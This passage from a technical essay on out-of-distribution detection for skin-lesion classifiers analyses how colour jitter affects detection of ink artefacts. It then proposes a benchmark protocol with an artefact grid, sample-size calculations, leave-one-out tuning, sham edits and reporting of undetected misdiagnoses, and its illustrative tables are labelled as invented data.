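With heavy jitter, 15 of the 17 feature-based detectors improved on other ink and 11 improved on red ink. All 13 confidence-based detectors got worse on red ink at both settings. ASH and GAIA-A account for their average loss on other ink, and most of the others changed little. Maximum softmax probability, for example, went from 69.8% to 58.4% on red ink with heavy jitter, and from 68.7% to 71.7% on other ink. Jitter reversed these detectors' small colour gap and made it larger.

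Heavy jitter also lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean photographs by 5.5 points. From the original 90.8%, this would mean about 15 misdiagnoses in every 100 photographs instead of 9. Light jitter lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, yet most of the confidence-based detectors' decline on red ink had already occurred at that setting. Lower accuracy therefore cannot be the main reason for the decline.

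Jitter improved detection with the Mahalanobis score but did not close the gap between red ink and other ink. Light jitter gave 85.6% on red ink and 70.9% on other ink, and heavy jitter gave 87.3% and 75.2%. The gap was 13.3 points without jitter, 14.6 with light jitter and 12.2 with heavy jitter. Anthony and colleagues conclude that jitter does not reliably reduce the Invisible Gorilla Effect and that the projection is more consistent. But detection with heavy jitter was about as good as with the projection on other ink, and about 10 points better on red ink. A hospital that could accept only a negligible loss of accuracy would have to choose between light jitter, which is better on red ink, and the projection, which is better on the much more common purple and black ink.

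Anthony and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested light jitter with a vision transformer. 15 of the 17 feature-based detectors improved on other ink, while maximum softmax probability dropped from 69.2% to 48.8% on red ink. Some details are uncertain because the main paper and its supplement disagree on a few values. For example, the AUROC for ReAct with light jitter on other ink is 64.5% in one and 70.5% in the other.

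This jitter is also an incomplete test of whether colour matters, because the listed settings do not include hue. The classifier was trained on lesions that were brighter, darker or greyer than usual, but never on green or purple ones. Randomly changing the hue would be a more direct test, though it might reduce accuracy further if the classifier relies on a lesion's colour for diagnosis.

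## A test protocol that would reveal the gaps

Researchers found most of the weaknesses described so far only when they sorted artefacts by colour, edited images or compared layers. A benchmark designer can use the five steps below to include these checks from the start. Each step builds on published practice. The additions in the last column are proposals, and no published study seems to have combined them.

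| Step | Published practice | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to reject | Define OOD groups by exclusion criteria | A written rule based on the cost of errors |
| Build a grid | Vary one property, such as size or brightness | Cross type, colour, size and position on the same photographs |
| Choose settings | Keep a third dataset for the final test | Leave out one artefact type at a time |
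| Check the grid | Natural artefacts, unit tests, toy examples | Sham edits that add nothing visible |
| Report | AUROC for each group | Every cell, with undetected wrong diagnoses and a second measurement of the worst cell |

### Deciding what to reject

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag images that look unfamiliar but belong to a known class. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that treating them as OOD contradicts machine learning's main goal of generalising beyond the training data. On this view, a good classifier diagnoses the inked mole correctly and a good detector does not flag the photograph. Zhang and colleagues follow this principle in their benchmark.

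Anthony and colleagues reply that some artefacts hide, distort or remove the evidence. A pen mark over the border of a lesion doesn't change the correct label, but the photograph may no longer contain enough information to support it. They would reject such a photograph even if the classifier gave the right answer, because it would have done so by luck. Their reply is convincing for marks that cover the lesion. But ink beside a lesion leaves the evidence intact, so if it lowers accuracy, better training might be the right remedy. (Anthony and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues among the works that treat covariate shift as OOD, although that benchmark counts covariate-shifted images as ID.)

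A third option is to label images as ID or OOD according to the classifier's predictions. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes a criterion by Averly and Chao that does this for both new classes and covariate-shifted images. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes a similar approach, failure detection, in which a covariate-shifted image counts as ID only if the classifier gets it right. The detector is then not penalised for rejecting an image that the classifier would get wrong. However, the same photograph can be ID for one network and OOD for another, so their results no longer come from the same test. This approach also rewards the detector for accepting answers that are right by luck, which Anthony and colleagues want it to reject.

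A hospital could settle the matter by comparing costs. Suppose each withheld diagnosis costs $r$, because a doctor has to examine the case, and each wrong diagnosis that goes out costs $w$. If the classifier misdiagnoses a share $p$ of the photographs with a certain artefact, accepting them costs $pw$ per photograph on average and rejecting them costs $r$. Rejecting them all is cheaper when

$$\frac{w}{r} > \frac{1}{p}$$

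In the skin study, $p$ is about 9% for clean photographs, 18% for black ink and 29% for purple ink, so the break-even ratios are about 11, 5.5 and 3.4. A hospital that considers a wrong diagnosis five times as bad as a referral would reject purple ink and accept black ink. At a ratio of eight, it would reject both. This assumes that the doctor's diagnosis is correct, and the error rates may partly reflect differences between the lesions. The designer should write the rule down before the test, so that they can't excuse a miss afterwards by deciding that the classifier should have handled that group anyway.

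The rule also needs a list of groups to apply to. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, suggest taking them from the criteria that researchers use to exclude patients from a study. They distinguish fixed criteria, such as age, from changeable ones, such as treatment, and add new diseases as a third category. If there are too few excluded patients, the designer can withhold a group from training instead. The skin photographs with ink or charts are an excluded group of this kind.

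Zadorozhny and colleagues applied their guidelines to numerical records from an intensive care unit in Amsterdam rather than to images, with the task of predicting which patients would die or return within seven days of discharge. One of their tests would also be useful for artefacts. They grouped patients by days left before discharge and expected detection to improve the further patients were from discharge, as it did for five of the six detectors. In a grid of artefacts, detection should likewise improve with size, and a detector that finds small marks more easily than large ones would need an explanation.

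### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Even when the rule for rejection is clear, a detector may not measure what the rule requires. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that most detectors measure something other than the probability that an image comes from a different distribution. Feature-based detectors measure whether the image's features are far from those of the training images, and logit-based detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose.

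Failures in both directions support the argument. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from in-distribution images with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Conversely, in-distribution ImageNet photographs that show several objects produce uncertain predictions, and detectors based on logits separated them from new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

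A more accurate model of the training data does not necessarily detect OOD data better, and a detector that does well on one shift can fail on the opposite shift. In an example from the same paper, the training and OOD data are single numbers drawn from normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the training data rates numbers as more anomalous the farther they lie from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, rates higher numbers as more anomalous and gets about 92%, because the OOD data tend to be higher than the training data. If the OOD mean were −2 instead, the accurate model would still get about 86%, but the wrong model would get about 8%.

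Li and colleagues also find that the usual remedies do not fully solve the problem. They used a linear probe like Long and colleagues' to estimate the best that any feature-based detector could do. Even with the largest network they tested, the probe's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a difficult set of new classes. Outlier exposure lowered the classifier's accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose deliberately between generalising and detecting, and they would often prefer a classifier that copes with mild changes such as noise or a different hospital.

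The argument is strongest for new classes, because a classifier isn't trained to learn features that identify classes it has never seen. Artefacts, however, add something visible to the image, which the features may capture even if it doesn't help with classification. A detector that doesn't directly measure whether an image is out of distribution can also be right often enough to be useful, and we can test how often. But the argument does make it risky to assume that a detector that does well on one artefact will find another, which is a reason to test many combinations.

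If a detector misses green ink, a linear probe can show whether the designer needs a different score or a different layer or network.

### A grid of artefacts on the same photographs

Published experiments usually vary one property at a time. Anthony and colleagues varied the brightness of squares on X-rays, and Anthony and Kamnitsas varied the size. These designs can miss weaknesses that appear only with certain combinations of properties. For example, colour may matter for thin pen lines but not for large charts. Testing every combination of artefact type, colour, size and position would reveal such weaknesses.

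A colour's distance from the ROI colour can be confused with its brightness, as with the charts recoloured black, so the grid should include colours that are equally far from the lesion colour but differ in brightness. The following five would work for the average lesion in the skin study.

| Colour | RGB | Distance from lesion colour | Mean of the three channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion brown | (176, 116, 77) | 0 | 123 |
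| Darker brown | (129, 85, 56) | 60 | 90 |
| Olive | (127, 146, 96) | 61 | 123 |
| Very dark brown | (82, 54, 36) | 120 | 57 |
| Green | (78, 176, 115) | 121 | 123 |

If detection falls equally for very dark brown and green, distance from the lesion colour is a good explanation, but if it falls only for very dark brown, brightness is a better one. Lesions differ in colour, so the designer should apply these shifts to each lesion's mean colour instead of using the same five colours on every photograph.

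A reasonable grid might combine the five colours with three types of artefact (pen line, ruler and round sticker), three sizes (0.5%, 2% and 8% of the image) and two positions (touching the lesion or well away from it). This gives 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 90 cells. Marks that cover part of the lesion belong in a separate block, since they may destroy the evidence and the rejection rule may treat them differently.

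Every artefact goes on the same clean photographs and keeps the same outline in all five colours. A difference in detector performance between two colours then can't come from the patient, the camera or the shape of the mark. Anthony and colleagues used this design for their squares on X-rays, but extending it to 90 combinations is a proposal.

### How many photographs the grid needs

Reusing photographs also makes the test much smaller. For each OOD image, let $v$ be the share of clean images with a lower score. The AUROC is the average of $v$, so its precision depends on how much $v$ varies among OOD images. If two colours have variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and appear on different photographs, the number of photographs per colour needed to detect a gap $\delta$ is

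$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, (\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the gap. This version of the formula assumes that both colours share several thousand clean images, enough to make the sampling error from those images negligible.

If the true AUROCs are 70% and 65%, the Hanley–McNeil approximation gives variances of $2A^2/(1+A) - A^2$, or about 0.086 and 0.090. Detecting the 5-point difference then requires 7.84 × 0.176 / 0.05², or about 550 photographs per colour.

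A paired design uses the same photographs for both colours. A photograph that already looks unusual tends to get a high $v$ in either colour, and subtracting one colour's value from the other's cancels this shared variation. If the correlation between the two values is $\rho$, the number of test images required falls to about $(1-\rho)$ times the number for an unpaired design.

The full grid has 18 combinations of type, size and position, so comparing each of the four other colours with lesion brown takes 72 tests. If colour had no effect, three or four of these would still look significant at the 5% level by chance. Dividing the significance level by 72 (the Bonferroni correction) prevents this and raises the critical value from 1.96 to about 3.39.

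| Design | Photographs for one comparison | For all 72 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 550 per colour | 1,260 per colour |
| Paired, correlation 0.5 | 280 | 630 |
| Paired, correlation 0.8 | 110 | 250 |
| Paired, correlation 0.9 | 55 | 130 |

An entirely unpaired grid would need 90 × 1,260, or about 113,000, different photographs, while the skin study had only 6,316 clean test images. If the correlation is 0.8, the paired grid needs only 250 photographs, each copied 90 times, or 22,500 images to score. The true correlation is unknown and will depend on the detector and the size of the artefact, so the designer should estimate it from a small pilot before fixing the number of photographs.

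By the same formula, a study using the 22 natural photographs of red ink and 22 of green would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap were at least about 25 points.

### Settings chosen on other artefacts

Testers should choose a detector's layer and other settings using artefacts that don't appear in the final test. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) introduced a scheme for this called OD-test, which uses three datasets: the classifier's training data, one set of outliers for tuning, and a different set of outliers for the final test.

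To test maximum softmax probability, the designer first trains a classifier on the source data, then finds the threshold that best separates held-out source images from the tuning outliers. The designer measures accuracy at that threshold on new source images and the test outliers, repeats the procedure for every suitable choice of tuning and test outliers, and averages the results. Accuracy at a fixed threshold is a stricter measure than AUROC here, because the threshold has to work on outliers that were not used to choose it.

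Shafaei and colleagues trained a binary classifier to separate source images from one set of outliers, and it was almost perfect on held-out images from the same two datasets. On outliers from a third dataset, its accuracy averaged 68%, where guessing would give 50%. More flexible detectors tended to lose the most accuracy. ODIN did best on larger images, but its accuracy on them still averaged below 80%. These averages cover 308 combinations of three datasets, compared with 46 pairs in the conventional test. But the combinations reuse a small number of datasets, so the 308 results are far from independent.

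For artefacts, the natural equivalent is to leave out one type at a time. The designer chooses the settings using stickers and rulers, tests them on pen lines, then repeats this with each other type left out. Anthony and colleagues came close to this when they chose feature directions using charts and tested them on ink, but their main results use the best settings for each artefact.

The invented AUROCs below show how much this can matter.

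| Layer | Pen lines | Stickers | Rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 62% | 95% | 70% |
| Middle | 74% | 85% | 78% |
| Late | 70% | 60% | 66% |

Choosing the best layer for each artefact gives 74% on pen lines, 95% on stickers and 78% on rulers, an average of 82%. If we leave out pen lines when choosing the layer, the early layer has the best average on the other two types (82.5%), but it gets only 62% on pen lines. If we leave out stickers or rulers instead, the middle layer has the best average, and it gets 85% on stickers and 78% on rulers. The average across the three left-out artefacts is 75%. Most people would judge the detector's performance on pen lines quite differently at 62% than at 74%.

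The three rounds can select different layers, so their average evaluates the method of choosing a layer rather than a single detector. A hospital that tuned on all three types would choose the middle layer and get 74% on pen lines. The 62% is a better guide to what might happen with a fourth, untested type.

Li and colleagues raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average by keeping only the feature directions most useful for a particular OOD set. But these selections did not always transfer to other sets. With a vision transformer, the directions that helped most on one set of new classes made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals.

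Colours need the same treatment, because green pen lines are no longer a fair test of an unfamiliar colour if green stickers helped to choose the layer. A stricter version leaves both one artefact type and one colour out of tuning. The tuning photographs must also show different patients from the test photographs, because copies of the same lesion share much more than the artefact.

### Natural artefacts, sham edits and toy tests

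Synthetic marks may be easier or harder to detect than real ones, so the protocol needs natural artefacts as a check. Comparisons are most useful for common colours. For an AUROC near 64%, the sampling error is about 1.5 points either way with the 1,481 photographs of purple ink, and about 2 points with the 839 of black ink. The result for red ink is so imprecise that almost any synthetic result would agree with it.

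To compare synthetic ink with real ink, the designer would add purple and black lines to the clean photographs, matching the size and position of real marks. The scores are unlikely to match exactly, because the real marks are on different lesions. If the gap between purple and black is similar for real and synthetic ink, the grid's results on colour probably apply to real ink too. If the detector scores 64% on real purple ink and 90% on synthetic purple ink, the synthetic marks are too easy to detect and may hide differences between colours.

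Sham edits would measure how much a detector responds to traces of editing. The designer uses the same software and outline as for a pen line, but fills the outline with the texture of the surrounding skin. If the photographs are a random sample of the clean ones and the edit leaves no trace, the AUROC should be about 50%. If it is 65%, the detector is responding to the editing, and its scores on coloured marks are probably inflated too. Some detectors' results changed greatly on the recoloured charts, whatever the new colour, and a sham edit could have shown whether editing traces were the reason.

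The protocol should also include cheap tests for obvious failures, such as the all-black images from *In or Out?* and Balachandran's check for trained classes that carry an OOD label. Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2026), in *phepy*, add three toy examples that need no images at all:

- In the line test, the training points lie along a line in two dimensions, and any point off the line is OOD.
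- In the circle test, they lie around a distorted circle with nothing inside it.
- In the haystack test, each point has ten features, one of which is always the same, and any point with a different value for that feature is OOD.

The Mahalanobis score passes the line test and fails the other two. It fails on the circle because it assumes the training points form a single cloud. If they are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, the variance in each direction is 1/2, so every training point scores 1² / (1/2) = 2. The empty centre scores 0, which makes it look more normal than any training point. An artefact that moved a photograph's features into a similar gap would lower the score instead of raising it.

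Krumbiegel and colleagues attribute the failure on the haystack to the number of dimensions, but the way the software handles zero variance may explain it better. A constant feature has zero variance, and the formula divides by the variance. Some software avoids dividing by zero by using a pseudo-inverse, which gives the feature no weight, so the score does not change when the feature does. If the software instead added 0.01 to every variance, a shift of 0.5 in the constant feature would contribute 0.5² / 0.01 = 25 to the score, compared with about 9 from the other nine features together for a typical training point.

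The same problem could occur in an image classifier. A ReLU layer may have a feature that is zero for every clean photograph and responds only to green ink. That feature would be an ideal warning signal, but a pseudo-inverse would discard it. Toy tests can expose such faults in minutes, but they can't estimate how many inked photographs a detector will miss.

### What to report

The results should include the AUROC for every cell, the share of images missed at the threshold the hospital would use, and the number of wrong diagnoses that pass the detector. The table below uses invented data and shows six of the 90 cells, all with artefacts of the same size and position. Each cell has 250 photographs, and the threshold lets 80% of clean photographs pass.

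| Artefact (invented data) | AUROC | Missed | Misdiagnosed | Misdiagnosed and missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker, lesion brown | 97 ± 2% | 4% | 10% | 1 of 250 |
| Sticker, green | 96 ± 2% | 5% | 10% | 1 of 250 |
| Sticker, very dark brown | 94 ± 2% | 9% | 11% | 2 of 250 |
| Pen, lesion brown | 90 ± 3% | 17% | 14% | 6 of 250 |
| Pen, green | 88 ± 3% | 21% | 16% | 8 of 250 |
| Pen, very dark brown | 57 ± 4% | 72% | 25% | 45 of 250 |
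| All six | 87% | 21% | 14% | 63 of 1,500 |

Very dark pen marks cause 45 of the 63 wrong diagnoses that nobody catches. These marks harm the classifier most, and the detector finds them little better than chance. The respectable average AUROC of 87% hides this weakness, as does the low overall rate of uncaught errors (4% of the photographs).

The last column has to be calculated by counting individual photographs, because multiplying the share missed by the share misdiagnosed is correct only if misses and misdiagnoses are independent. A confidence-based detector may catch more of the misdiagnosed photographs than of the others, but it catches fewer of them when an artefact makes the classifier confidently wrong.

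The intervals should cover variation among both photographs and trained classifiers. If $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of $v$ among the $n$ photographs and $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation among $S$ training runs, the standard error of the average AUROC is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_v^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{S}}$$

For an AUROC near 70%, $\sigma_v$ is about 29 points. With 250 photographs, and 25 classifiers whose AUROCs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error is √(1.9² + 0.6²), or about 2 points. For a hospital that trains its own classifier by the same method, the standard error rises to √(1.9² + 3²), or about 3.5 points, because the hospital will use a single network rather than the average of 25.

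The designer can estimate the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of photographs and training runs. Each draw of a photograph must include all 90 of its copies, because treating the copies as separate patients would make the average over the grid look far more precise than it is.

The worst cell needs a second measurement. If all 90 cells had the same true AUROC and independent errors of 1.9 points, the lowest result would be nearly 5 points too low on average. Shared photographs reduce this error but do not eliminate it. The designer should therefore set aside some clean photographs, add the worst cell's artefact to them, and report the new AUROC beside the original one.

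Zadorozhny and colleagues also report an AUROC for each group, but some groups are very small. They find it reassuring that most detectors recognised patients who had died more easily than patients transferred to another hospital's intensive care unit. Only ten patients had died, and they were split into groups of four and six. For a group of four with an AUROC of 90%, the 95% interval would be about 20 points either way.

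They leave open how to combine the groups and choose a detector, saying that this depends on the application. A hospital could sensibly set a maximum number of undetected wrong diagnoses per 100 photographs in any cell and discard detectors that exceed it. It could then choose the remaining detector with the fewest such errors overall, weighting each cell by how often the artefact occurs in its clinic. With a maximum of 5 per 100, the invented detector would fail because it leaves 18 wrong diagnoses per 100 photographs undetected when the pen marks are very dark.

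### Limits of the grid

A grid covers only the properties that someone thought to vary. The 90 cells include no blurred ink, reflections, hair or photographs with two artefacts at once. Zadorozhny and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their guidelines, which assume some knowledge of the groups a detector will encounter. Identifying a missing property is harder than adding it to the grid. With four levels of blur, the grid would grow to 360 cells and 288 comparisons, but at a correlation of 0.8, the number of photographs would rise only from about 250 to 300, although the computer would have more copies to score.

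Hospitals can partly make up for this once the detector is in use. If a person inspects 300 randomly chosen photographs that the detector accepted and none contains an artefact that the grid lacks, such artefacts probably occur in fewer than 1% of accepted photographs (the upper end of a 95% interval, roughly 3 / 300). Any such artefact the person finds can be added to the grid as a new row.

Sham edits reveal traces such as a sharp edge, but not what the synthetic ink lacks. Real ink may shine, soak into the skin or follow its folds, and a detector may rely on these details. Comparing synthetic with natural marks can show that the synthetic ones lack something, but not what.

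Once a grid is public, developers can also tune their detectors to it. A developer who sees that a detector misses very dark pen marks can add similar marks to the training data and raise the score in that cell, but the detector may still miss dark purple marks. The organisers could publish some artefact types for tuning and keep others private for the final test, as in OD-test. They could also replace the private types from time to time. But outsiders could not inspect the private images, so mistakes like those that audits found in public test sets might go unnoticed.
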